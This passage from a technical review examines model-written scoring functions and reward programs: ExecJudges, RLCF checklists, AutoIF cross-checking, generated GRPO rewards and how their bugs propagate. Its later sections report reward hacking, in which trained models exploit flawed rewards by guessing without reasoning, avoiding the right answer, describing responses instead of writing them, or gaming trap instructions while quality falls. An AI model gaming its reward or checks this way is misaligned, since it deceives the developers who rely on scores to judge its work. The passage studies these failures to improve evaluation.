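| Functions by GPT-5.5 (no tools / NLTK and spaCy / wider set) | 53 / 52 / 48% | 81 / 80 / 82% | 64 / 74 / 66% |
| Functions by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 / 43 / 52% | 82 / 70 / 87% | 75 / 58 / 59% |
| Functions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 51 / 42% | 76 / 67 / 91% | 65 / 63 / 70% |

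The best functions beat the Qwen judge on all three benchmarks, but a different combination of writer model and tools won each time, and picking the best of nine after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. On HealthBench, only one of the nine versions beat the judge, by one point, and a score of 53% on 255 pairs is hard to distinguish from chance. The baseline is also weak. On ArgQuality, the smaller judge Qwen3-14B reached 65% when it gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion, which left 17 pairs tied. When it scored each criterion from 1 to 10, it reached 90%, about one pair short of the best functions.

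### Defects in code that runs

Dhole and colleagues describe no trial run of the functions before scoring, but a trial run would not have caught the defects they report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function for the accuracy of medical answers that declares a maximum of 20, but its six parts are worth at most 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 points, which add up to 19. A range check misses this error because every output lies between 0 and 20. The error is harmless when the system compares two responses to the same query, because it divides both scores by the same number. But a developer who kept only answers scoring above 95% would reject even a flawless answer, which gets exactly 95%.

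The printed code has worse faults than this one. The same function looks for contradictions by searching for pairs such as "should" and "should not". Any text that contains "should not" also contains "should", so an answer that warns a patient what they should not take loses half of the three points for consistency. An answer that also says a drug is "not recommended" triggers a second pair and scores −1 for consistency.

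GPT-5.5's function for cogency searches for its marker words anywhere in the text, even inside other words. The sentence "The person was tired" earns two points for a conclusion and one for a logical link because "person" contains "so", and one for a premise because "was" contains "as". Despite such errors, GPT-5.5's functions without tools picked the better argument in 81% of pairs, probably because longer and better organised arguments contain words from more of the lists.

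The most damaging defect Dhole and colleagues found was in wrappers, functions that should call a library. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes wrote wrappers that did little or nothing. Its HealthBench functions with NLTK and spaCy took about 5 milliseconds per query, while the other two models' functions with the same libraries took 393 and 541. Their accuracy was 43%, compared with 48% for the same model's functions without tools. On the other benchmarks, accuracy fell from 82% to 70% and from 75% to 58%. Nobody repaired the wrappers and measured again, so it is uncertain how much of the loss they caused. A wrapper that does nothing never crashes, but logging running times could have exposed the problem, because the code with heavy libraries ran faster than the code without them.

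### How ExecJudges writes and tests a program

ExecJudges grades search results. The raw material is a test collection: a set of queries, a pool of passages that search systems returned for each query, and human grades for how well each passage answers. The writer model, Claude Opus 5.5, receives the following for each query:

- the query itself, with a longer description where the collection has one
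- the official definitions of the grades
- the share of passages that received each grade in past judgments
- one human-graded passage per grade from each of three other queries
- five ungraded passages from the query's own pool, to show the format
- the rules on tools

The tool rules allow Python's standard library, some light numerical and text libraries, and a small toolkit that splits sentences, extracts dates and numbers, and computes BM25, a standard score for keyword matches. The rules forbid language models, embeddings and any code the program generates for itself. A program must be deterministic and handle 500 passages in under a minute. The sandbox enforces the import rules and hard time limits of up to 30 minutes per query on the larger collections.

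Unlike the functions described so far, an ExecJudges program receives the whole pool in one call, so it can compare passages with each other. However, an exception that the program does not catch stops the grading of every passage. A program that crashes on 0.5% of passages has a 63% chance of failing on a pool of 200, a typical size for the smallest collection, and fails almost every time on a pool of 1,400.

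The pipeline runs each new program on test passages from the pool. If the program fails or breaks the tool rules, the writer model gets one chance to repair it. Agichtein and colleagues allow this repair mainly in case the connection to the model times out. They do not report how many passages the test uses or whether it excludes the five in the prompt, so some may not be held out.

They also do not report how many programs failed, how many the writer model repaired, or what happens to a program that fails twice, but their program counts offer indirect evidence. Five collections have exactly three programs for every query, 888 in all. A sixth, on Covid research, has 131 of the expected 141 programs, and the model's API had refused some requests on five topics about the biology of the virus. Crashes therefore do not seem to have permanently eliminated any programs. The filter served as a safeguard,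 and the quality differences described below are among programs that passed it.

### From three programs to one grade

A program returns yes/no answers about each passage, and a fixed formula outside the generated code turns them into a grade from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it is not on the subject of the query, 1 if it is on the subject but contains no answer, 3 if it gives the exact answer and is mainly about the query, and 2 otherwise. For two collections that use a scale from 0 to 2, the program answers only two questions.

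This division of labour prevents grades outside the scale, but it does not seem to improve the judging. In a side experiment, programs that returned a grade directly agreed with the human assessors about as well as programs that answered the four questions. Programs that returned only "relevant" or "not relevant" did clearly worse.

The writer model writes three programs per query, independently and from the same prompt. The final grade is the mean of the programs' grades, rounded down. For the query about the founding of the Salvation Army, one passage mentions only that the organisation's name came into use in 1878. The programs gave it 1, 0 and 1, so the mean of 0.67 became 0, which was also the human grade. Because the mean is rounded down, a passage gets a 3 only if all three programs give it a 3, and it gets a 0 whenever the three grades add up to 2 or less.

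### Agreement with human assessors

The human grades come from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards institute. Five of the seven collections are from its Deep Learning track (DL 2019 to DL 2023), where most queries are short questions and the documents are passages. The other two are Robust04, which contains news articles, and TREC-COVID, which contains research abstracts.

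Plain accuracy would be a misleading measure here. On Robust04, 96.5% of the documents are irrelevant, so a program that always answers "irrelevant" is right 96.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The useless program disagrees with the assessors on 3.5% of documents. "Relevant" makes up 1.75% of the program's and assessors' combined verdicts, so two verdicts drawn at random differ 2 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 = 3.4% of the time. Alpha is therefore about −0.02, no better than chance. The ordinal version of alpha in the table below also penalizes a gap of three grades more than a gap of one. The LLM judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages per call.

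| Collection | ExecJudges, no labels | LLM judge, no labels | ExecJudges, 16 labels | LLM judge, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

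Without labels, the programs match the judge on the first four collections and score lower on the other three. Agichtein and colleagues developed their prompts on DL 2019 and 2020 and ran a pilot on DL 2021, so three of the four collections where the programs match the judge also shaped the method. On DL 2022, which did not shape the method, a version of the judge that reads one passage at a time scored 0.577, compared with 0.513 for the programs. Some entries in the table come from separate single runs, and the researchers treat gaps below 0.04 in those as ties.

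The rounding rule also depends on the development data. Single programs graded too high on that data, by 0.27 of a grade on DL 2021, so rounding down helped. On TREC-COVID, single programs graded too low, and rounding down made this worse. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given an alpha of 0.576 instead of 0.508.

With sixteen labelled passages per query, the programs outperformed the judge on DL 2019 to 2022, even though the judge received the same labels. The first four labels, one for each grade, produced more than half of the gain on the three development and pilot collections. But the experimenters picked the passages to cover all grades, which is possible only if someone has already graded them. When they instead labelled the three passages with the highest BM25 scores, as an assessor could do in practice, agreement hardly changed. An unbalanced set of labels can even lower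 agreement. In one experiment on DL 2020, the writer model received 64 labels per query, with fewer than five on average for relevant passages, and alpha for relevant against irrelevant fell from 0.50 without any labels to between 0.33 and 0.38.

The labels reflect one panel's opinion. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had people judge Deep Learning passages again and found an overlap with the original judgments of only 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies on other collections. Yet search systems ranked in much the same order under both sets of judgments, with a Kendall's tau of 0.897. Tau is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 95% of pairs agree.

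ExecJudges reaches a similar tau without labels, between 0.87 and 0.91 on DL 2019 to 2022. Its programs can separate strong search systems from weak ones, but they can't reliably order the strong ones. Among the ten best systems of DL 2022, tau was 0.244, so the programs ordered only 62% of pairs correctly. Programs that seem adequate for ranking systems may also grade individual passages badly. A crude method that ranks passages by text similarity and cuts the ranking into grades reached a tau above 0.85 on DL 2019 and 2020, but its alpha was 0.38 or less.

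### The same tests with a weaker writer model

Agichtein and colleagues also replaced Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without changing the prompts, tests or repair step.

| Writer model | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, no labels | 0.613 | 0.483 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no labels | 0.486 | 0.393 | 0.344 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 16 labels | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.750 |
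| GPT-OSS-120B, 16 labels | 0.521 | 0.467 | 0.438 |

All six differences are significant at the 1% level. The weaker model's programs went through the same filter, but on DL 2021 their agreement with the assessors was about half that of the stronger model's programs. Even with 16 labels per query, they did worse than the stronger model's programs did with none. They tended to grade too low, by 0.14 to 0.48 of a grade on average, which is consistent with rules too narrow to match good answers phrased in unexpected words.

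This comparison is the most direct evidence in either study that running without errors is only weak evidence that a program scores well. A crash test cannot distinguish a function from its exact opposite, but reversed functions might be rare in practice. Here, two writer models given the same instructions produced working programs of very different quality, and neither set was contrived. For a pipeline without labels, the choice of writer model probably matters far more than the number of test passages.

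The number of programs each model lost at the test step is unknown, which is a gap in the experiment. If the weaker model lost many, the filter removed more programs than the final scores suggest, but the programs that produced those scores still passed it.

### Good passages that every program missed

Without labels, ExecJudges' largest error was missing excellent passages. It gave grade 0 to 26% of the passages that assessors graded 3 on DL 2019, and to 28% on DL 2020. The LLM judge that reads one passage at a time missed 24% on DL 2019 and 17% on DL 2020.

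Under the rounding rule, a passage gets a final grade of 0 only if its three grades add up to 2 or less. In each of these errors, therefore, none of the three programs gave the passage a 3, and at least one gave it a 0. In each year, four queries account for at least 90% of the errors, and most other queries have hardly any. Apparently, every program the writer model wrote for those few queries used the wrong criteria for what counts as an answer.

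One such query is "What is cold bridging", from DL 2022. All its programs searched for a fixed phrase that a good passage did not contain. Another query from that year is for an example of what a family advocate does. The assessors gave grade 2 to a passage on the duties of a child advocate, but the programs written without labels, which accepted mainly family and parent advocates, gave it grade 0. The labelled passages for this query included some on victim and nurse advocates with grade 2, and the programs written from them accept other advocates who work with families or children. Using 16 labels cut the share of top passages with grade 0 to 1.2% on DL 2019 and 8.1% on DL 2020.

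The strictness of code sometimes helps. For a query about the name for a baby nurse, one passage explains that the first name Fatima means "baby's nurse". The LLM judge gave the passage a 2, while the programs gave it a 0, as the assessor did.

Disagreement among the three programs does not reveal these failures, so a pipeline cannot use it to find the bad queries without labels. On DL 2022, Robust04 and TREC-COVID, the programs for a query disagreed on an average of 24%, 7% and 22% of its documents, respectively, but this share had no significant correlation with the programs' agreement with the assessors.

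### Corrections that did not carry over

Each large error traces back to a term list or a pattern in the code. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of showing the writer model its mistakes and asking for better code. In one, the model revised each program after seeing its errors on 16 labelled passages, which hardly helped on other passages. The model had written the programs from the same 16 labels, so the revision drew on evidence it had already used.

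The other three attempts looked for lessons that would hold across queries:

- The writer model revised the shared code that turns answers into grades, using 57 queries from DL 2019 and 2020. Over four rounds, alpha on 37 other queries changed by between −0.014 and +0.003.
- It revised the guidance in its own prompt. The one version that kept within the length limit lowered alpha on other queries by 0.010.
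- It wrote grading guidelines from ten labelled queries per year. They lowered alpha on the remaining queries by 0.017 on DL 2019 and by 0.037 on DL 2021.

A fitted rule for turning the four answers into grades also lost between 0.02 and 0.05 on new queries, probably because the errors are specific to particular queries. For example, knowing that a child advocate counts as a family advocate does not help with a question about insulation. Labels for the current query help when the writer model sees them before it writes, but a few labelled errors from other queries mostly teach it the quirks of those examples.

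### What averaging repairs

Using three programs per query instead of one raised alpha by 0.016 to 0.031 on the development and pilot collections, and most of the gain came from the second program. Two more programs added less than 0.01. By comparison, writing the same program again could change alpha by up to 0.024.

A short calculation shows why the gain runs out. Suppose each program's error has variance s², and the errors of any two programs have correlation r. The error of the mean of k programs then has variance

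s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), averaging three programs cuts the variance to a third. If r is 0.5, three programs cut it only to 67%, and no number of programs can bring it below 50%, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. It also doesn't remove a common bias: if all three programs grade 0.27 too high, so does their mean. In ExecJudges, rounding corrects that bias.

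The same problem arose earlier in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a vote decides the output. The method assumes that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

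In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They requested 69 programs from 23 models in three programming languages and kept those that gave the correct output on all 200 test cases. This screen is stricter than an execution filter because it checks answers, although 17 of the 21 rejected programs were missing or crashed at once. They then ran the remaining 48 on a million new cases, and 21 failed at least once. The worst failed on 1.05% of cases, which is within the 1.5% bound that the rule of three gives after 200 runs without a failure.

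At least two programs failed on 429 of the same cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures had a single cause. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Most of the agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

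Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the surviving programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. The vote eliminated the failures of the one very bad program, whose mistakes the others mostly didn't share, but any group with two programs that made the circle mistake still made it.

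ExecJudges takes its three programs from one model and one prompt, which is the least favourable arrangement. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of this on voting, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have brought, but only 27% when one model wrote all three. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. About a third of the programs that passed the study's light screen of three basic tests still failed other tests.

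Using several writer models or adding a different kind of grader should therefore make the errors more varied. On 7,402 passages from DL 2022, ExecJudges was off by two grades or more on about 570, and on 226 of these the LLM judge and the two other methods in the comparison were not off by that much. But a second writer model helps only if it is good enough. In a plain mean, a program from GPT-OSS-120B would count as much as one from Claude Opus 5.5. Giving the better program more weight, as PAJAMA's committees do, requires a way to tell which one is better, and the execution filter cannot provide it.

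## Checklist programs and other generated rewards in model training

When a scoring function supplies the reward for training a model, its errors affect what the model writes next, because training makes highly rewarded responses more common. This does not happen in ExecJudges, which grades passages that already exist. Two systems that train models with generated functions handle broken code differently. One keeps every program but ignores it on any response where it fails, while the other runs each function on dummy inputs before using it to train a model.

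### A separate checklist for each instruction

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which turns each instruction into a list of yes/no questions. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. The model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes each list by reading several responses of varying quality and identifying the ways a response could fail. It also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers produced lists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations.

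The model in training, usually the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes two responses to each instruction. The large model acts as the judge and gives each response 25 scores between 0 and 100 on each question, which the pipeline averages. If a question also has a program, the program's "yes" counts as 100 and its "no" as 0, and the question's score is the mean of the program's score and the judge's. The response's total score is the weighted mean over all questions. RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and trains the small model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

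### Code only for exact checks

The researchers try to prevent bad programs by limiting when the writer model may produce one. Their prompt says that a reliable, cheap human expert will handle every question without a program, though in practice an LLM judge does. The writer model may produce code only if it is completely sure that a simple Python function can check the requirement perfectly, and it must "never make ANY approximations". The prompt recommends deferring to the expert 95% of the time. Programs are meant for checking form, such as punctuation, the number of paragraphs or a required keyword. In one worked example, the writer model should defer on whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, because a plan can describe them in many ways.

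Another worked example shows that the rule is hard to follow. For the question "Does the generated text contain any Arabic?", the sample program checks for characters in the Unicode ranges for Arabic script. Those ranges also contain the letters of Persian and Urdu, so a text entirely in Persian would pass.

The translation request led to a worse error. One response was "¡Hola, ¿cómo estás?". The other began with a few Spanish words and continued with stray English, Chinese characters and punctuation. The program gave both responses 100, as would any program that just looks for characters such as "¿". The checklist judge gave 95.2 to the first and 0 to the second. If the program covers only the question about Spanish and the judge's scores apply to both questions, the totals are:

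- good translation: (97.6 + 95.2) / 2 = 96.4
- garbled text: (50 + 0) / 2 = 25

The garbled text gets 25 points that it does not deserve, but the good translation still wins easily. Averaging works here because the program gives both responses the same verdict, so the judge's scores decide which ranks higher. If the program passes only one response, that response gets (100 + j₁)/2 for the question and the other gets j₂/2, where j₁ and j₂ are the judge's scores. The first response then scores higher unless the judge gives it 0 and the second 100, which produces a tie. So when a program with reversed verdicts passes only one of the two responses, the worse one almost always scores higher on that question, even if the judge prefers the better one. Other questions on the list can still outweigh this error.

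A program that always returns "yes" does less damage. It adds 50 points to both responses and halves the difference between the judge's scores, so the question counts for half as much as it should.

### Skipping a program when it crashes

RLCF checks whether a program runs on each response it scores, instead of filtering programs in advance. If the program "successfully processes a response string", its result counts toward the score; otherwise, RLCF uses only the judge's score. This rule has two advantages over testing on held-out responses. It keeps a program that fails on one response in a hundred but is useful on the other 99. It also covers every response in the pipeline, because RLCF generates and scores them all before training starts. The paper describes the procedure as much simpler than AutoIF's, an earlier system that tests its checkers on generated cases.

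However, skipping a program changes the scale of the score. Function `a` from the bullet-point example returns the correct answer for every response that has bullets and crashes on those that have none. Suppose one response has four bullets and another has none. Both violate the criterion, and the judge gives each 40. The program returns "no" for the first, which lowers its score to 20, but crashes on the second, which keeps its 40. Training would then teach the model to produce no bullets rather than four.

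The same calculation works for any kind of response. Let c be the program's crash rate on that kind, and suppose that its verdicts are right whenever it runs. If the judge gives j to a response, the expected score for the question is

- bad response: j(1 + c)/2
- good response: (100 + j)/2 − c(100 − j)/2

For example, a judge might give bad responses 40 and good ones 80, while a program that never crashes gives them 20 and 90. If the program instead crashes on every response that contains a table, those responses get the judge's scores of 40 and 80. Bad responses with tables gain 20 points and good ones lose 10, so responses with tables score too high on average if fewer than two thirds of them are good. If the crash rate is the same for every kind of response, no kind gains an advantage, but crashes still shrink the average gap between good and bad responses.

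A simple remedy is to ignore the program for both responses in a pair if it crashes on either one. In the bullet-point example, both responses then score 40 on the question.

### Did the programs help?

The researchers trained models with and without the programs. The FollowBench figures below are hard satisfaction rates, or the percentages of instructions for which a response meets every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a response beats one from GPT-4.

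| Starting model and benchmark | Before training | RLCF without programs | RLCF with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, FollowBench | 71.4 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| Base, FollowBench | 38.8 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 19.6 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| Base, AlpacaEval | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.2 |

Programs raised the instruction-tuned model's score by 1.5 points but lowered the base model's by 3.6 points on FollowBench and 3.7 on Arena-Hard. Oddly, the instruction-tuned model did worse with programs on format constraints (64.0 against 68.7), which the programs were meant to check, and much better on content constraints (66.4 against 55.2). Noise may explain part of these results, since the researchers found moderate variation between trained models on another benchmark. The base model may also write more garbled text, where an undeserved score of 100 does the most harm, but no experiment tested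 that explanation.

These comparisons test the effect of using programs, so they don't show how much the rule for handling crashes matters. Testing that would require training on the same programs and responses with a different rule, such as discarding any program that crashes even once. The study reports no crash rates, so the rule may have affected many scores or hardly any.

### A reward that counts lines

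In RLCF, a program and an LLM judge both contribute to the score. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses generated functions directly as rewards. Kimi K2 wrote ten functions in each of five rounds. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained with each function for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before each new round, Kimi K2 received a ranking of all the functions so far.

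The top-ranked function, `thinking_steps_count`, never looks at the answer. It counts the non-empty lines in the part of the response reserved for reasoning, and gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. The paper reports an F1 of 0.787 for it. F1 usually describes how well a classifier's verdicts match the labels, but here it describes the trained model's answers to the 1,319 test problems. A correct answer counts as a true positive, a wrong one as a false positive, and a response without a readable answer as a false negative. Every problem falls into exactly one of these groups, so if a is the share of correct answers,

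F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

An F1 of 0.787 therefore means that the trained model solved 64.9% of the problems. The researchers chose F1 to balance correct answers against correct formatting, but under these definitions it always ranks the scoring functions in the same order as accuracy does. F1 does not measure how well a scoring function distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The line counter can be a poor measure of response quality and still a useful reward, partly because every run also used three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the correct answer. With only those three, the model solved 43.8% of the problems. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem, here four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once all four contain at least three lines of reasoning, the line counter adds 3 to each score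 and to the average, so it no longer affects which responses are reinforced. It therefore encourages the model to write out its steps and then has little further effect. About nine in ten of the trained model's test responses had at least three lines.

Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model was padding its reasoning to earn the reward. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines, compared with 5.51 for wrong ones, and a larger share of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This makes simple padding unlikely, though the researchers note that subtler tricks remain possible. The size of the gain is less certain, because the search ranked its functions on the same test problems used for the reported scores, which favours functions that did well by chance. Part of the gain could also come from formatting. A more lenient way of reading answers raised accuracy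 from 58.5% to 67.7% for a combination of three generated functions, but the paper does not report the lenient score for the run with only the fixed rewards.

### Functions that passed validation and ruined training

Before training, each function went through four checks. The pipeline rejected forbidden imports, executed the code in a restricted environment, rebuilt the function with access to only a few tools, and called it on dummy inputs to see whether it returned a list of numbers of the right length. This is a weaker test than running the function on held-out responses. Three functions that passed left the model far worse than the fixed rewards alone:

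- `efficiency_vs_accuracy` gives 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and smaller bonuses for correct answers with more. The model learned to write almost no reasoning and guess, and solved 3.0% of the problems.
- `thinking_no_answer_leak` subtracts a point if the correct answer appears in the reasoning and adds one if it does not. The model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning, and solved 5.5%.
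- `thinking_length_range` gives 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and subtracts one otherwise. The model cut its reasoning short on harder problems, and solved 9.4%.

Running these functions on thousands of real responses would not have revealed the problem, because they do what their code specifies. Labels would probably have exposed the second function, since sound reasoning usually reaches the right number and the function penalizes it for that. But the first function gives bonuses only for correct answers, so it could appear to work very well on labelled samples. It did harm by changing how the model behaved as training pushed it toward the largest bonus.

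The most informative test in this system is therefore the training run, which takes 40 to 50 minutes per function on one graphics card. For simulated control tasks, *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) avoids such runs. It ranks the generated functions that execute by whether they score an expert's recorded behaviour above noisy copies and other recordings.

### Why held-out responses go stale

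A held-out sample shows how a scoring function behaves on the responses a model currently writes. Training then moves the model towards responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough to cause this, even if the model never sees the function's code.

Suppose a scoring function correctly passes the 4% of a model's responses that meet a hard criterion, wrongly passes 1% that don't, and correctly rejects the remaining 95%. Its accuracy is 99%, and a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none that it wrongly passes. If training then eliminates the rejected responses and keeps the other two kinds in the same four-to-one ratio, the same function wrongly passes 20% of responses, and its accuracy falls to 80%. Accuracy falls further if exploiting the function's errors is easier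 to learn than meeting the criterion.

Crash rates can change in the same way. If a crash earns no reward, training tends to steer the model away from texts that crash the function. If the pipeline skips the crashed function, a response can get a higher reward than if the function had returned "no", as with the response without bullets, and training can make crashes more common. RLCF avoids this during scoring because it never scores the trained model's responses. GRPO samples new responses throughout training, so a test at the start covers only the earliest ones.

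### How far responses move

Nobody appears to have tracked how accurate the verdicts of model-written checkers are over a training run. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, and that these rates may understate how often a model in training finds exploitable errors. The closest measurements are of checkers written by people.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five model configurations on requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. The reward was the share of constraints that the checkers judged to be met. On new requests, the average score for meeting constraints rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When a model's response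 to a request failed the checkers before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average.

For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers also measured how much the responses had changed. Their average length fell from 485 to 152 tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the request without its constraints, the original model assigned an average probability of about 22% per token to the old responses and about 0.3% to the new ones, so a held-out sample from the original model would contain almost nothing like the new responses. The checkers may have judged these responses correctly, since a response can contain exactly five numbers and still fail to answer the question. Even checkers that judged each criterion perfectly would not prevent this, because no criterion required an answer.

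*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured such shortcuts with trap instructions. One trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model takes the shortcut if it returns the word "title" in brackets instead of writing a title. When the reward came only from scripts, a 7-billion-parameter model took a shortcut on up to 65.7% of the traps. It took fewer when a language model also checked whether each response did what the user wanted. A response had to pass both this check and the other checks to earn the reward, so passing a script could not make up for a missing answer, as it can in RLCF's average.

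Training can also exploit a judge's errors. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports that early RLCF models sometimes described the requested response instead of writing it, so the researchers added to every checklist a question about whether the response directly addresses the request. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares LLM judges used in training with a panel of reference judges. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15–21% of newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science, but these shares did not grow during training.

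However, models do not learn to exploit every scoring error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. In another, unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on separate tests. An error's effect therefore depends less on how often it occurs at first than on whether the model can learn to trigger it reliably.

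### Keeping the test up to date

Limiting how much the model changes during training is one way to keep a held-out sample relevant. Training methods often include a penalty for departing from the original model, and Yoon and colleagues tried several strengths. The strongest penalty returned Qwen3-1.7B's quality score to its original 3.98, but the constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 41.44 under the weak penalty. Their own method, CALIF, gives a bonus to responses about as probable under the original model as that model's own responses, and no reward to responses that are much more predictable. With CALIF, the constraint score reached 28.78 and the quality score 4.01. CALIF probably also keeps old samples useful for longer, because the new responses stay closer to them.

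Another way is to write new functions as the training data change. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent decides for each query and response whether its library already contains a suitable reward. If not, it downloads a reward model or writes a program, which must pass a code analysis and a trial run before joining the library. Models trained this way improved on average, but the library mixes programs with reward models, so the programs' share of the gain is unknown. The described checks run only when a program joins the library, so they don't test older programs on the model's later responses.

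A pipeline can avoid that gap by holding out prompts instead of responses. The current model answers the held-out prompts at regular intervals, and the filter runs every function on the new answers. Guo and colleagues use their trap instructions this way and keep them out of the reward so the model cannot learn to avoid them.

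## AutoIF: checkers tested on cases written by the same model

An execution filter has no labels, so it cannot detect a function that runs without errors but returns wrong verdicts. AutoIF, an early method for generating instruction checkers, has the writer model supply the labels too. For each instruction, the model writes several scoring functions and several test cases, each consisting of a text and the verdict it should receive. The pipeline then keeps the functions and cases that mostly agree. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, June 2024) describes the method, which Alibaba used to train its released Qwen2-Instruct models. Because one model writes both the functions and the cases, it can make the same mistake in both, and the pipeline then counts the mistake as agreement.

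### From an instruction to a training example

The pipeline starts from a hand-written list of instructions, such as "Use no words containing the letter 'E'", and proceeds as follows:

1. A language model extends the list with new instructions about the format of a response, choosing ones that a Python function can easily check.
2. The model answers the same prompt several times for each instruction. Every reply contains one scoring function, followed by three test cases.
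3. The pipeline drops functions that do not compile. It keeps a function only if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the cases, and a case only if more than half of the functions give its expected verdict. It drops any instruction left without a function or a case.
4. The model translates each remaining function back into an instruction. A small classifier compares this translation with the original, and the pipeline drops the instruction if the two contradict each other, which happens about 15% of the time.
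5. The pipeline combines each instruction with 16 real user queries, and the model writes eight responses to each combination. A response stays if more than half of the functions accept it.
6. The model scores how well each response fits the query and the instruction, and the pipeline drops those below 8 out of 10. This removes impossible combinations, such as a request for a news article with an instruction to answer in two words.

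The remaining responses become training examples. For preference training, the pipeline pairs a response that most functions accept with one that they all reject.

Step 3 includes a rough execution filter, since a function must run on a case to give the expected verdict. But the writer model invented the cases, often in the same reply as the function, so they may lack the odd formatting that makes functions crash on real responses. The functions first run on full responses in step 5, and that step's rules remove responses rather than functions.

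### How a correct function gets discarded

Cross-checking can catch some errors that an execution filter can't. If four functions are right and a fifth has its verdicts reversed, the fifth fails every correctly labelled case and is discarded. But the check measures only agreement, so it could not detect a reversal shared by every function and every expected verdict.

A model is unlikely to reverse everything, but it can easily repeat a smaller mistake. Suppose the instruction is to use fewer than 50 words. The model writes three functions, two of which wrongly accept texts of exactly 50 words. It also writes four cases, two of which are 50-word texts that it wrongly labels "yes".

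| Function | 10 words, "yes" | 80 words, "no" | 50-word email, "yes" | 50-word poem, "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `words < 50` (correct) | match | match | miss | miss | 0.5 |
| `words <= 50` | match | match | match | match | 1.0 |
| `not words > 50` | match | match | match | match | 1.0 |
| Share of functions that match | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | |

The pipeline keeps all four cases because more than half of the functions match each one. It discards the correct function, because matching exactly half of the cases is not enough, and keeps the two wrong ones, which have perfect scores. If only one case had the wrong label, the correct function would score 0.75 and be kept, but the two wrong functions would still outvote it on every 50-word response in step 5.

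If two of the three functions were correct instead, each mislabelled case would match only one function and be removed. The order of the checks would then matter. The correct functions would pass if the pipeline removed bad cases first, but would score 0.5 and fail if it first tested the functions on all four cases. Dong and colleagues put the check on cases first in their text, but their diagram puts the check on functions first.

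Writing more functions does not necessarily help. If each function independently makes a given mistake with probability q, most of three functions make it with probability

3q² − 2q³

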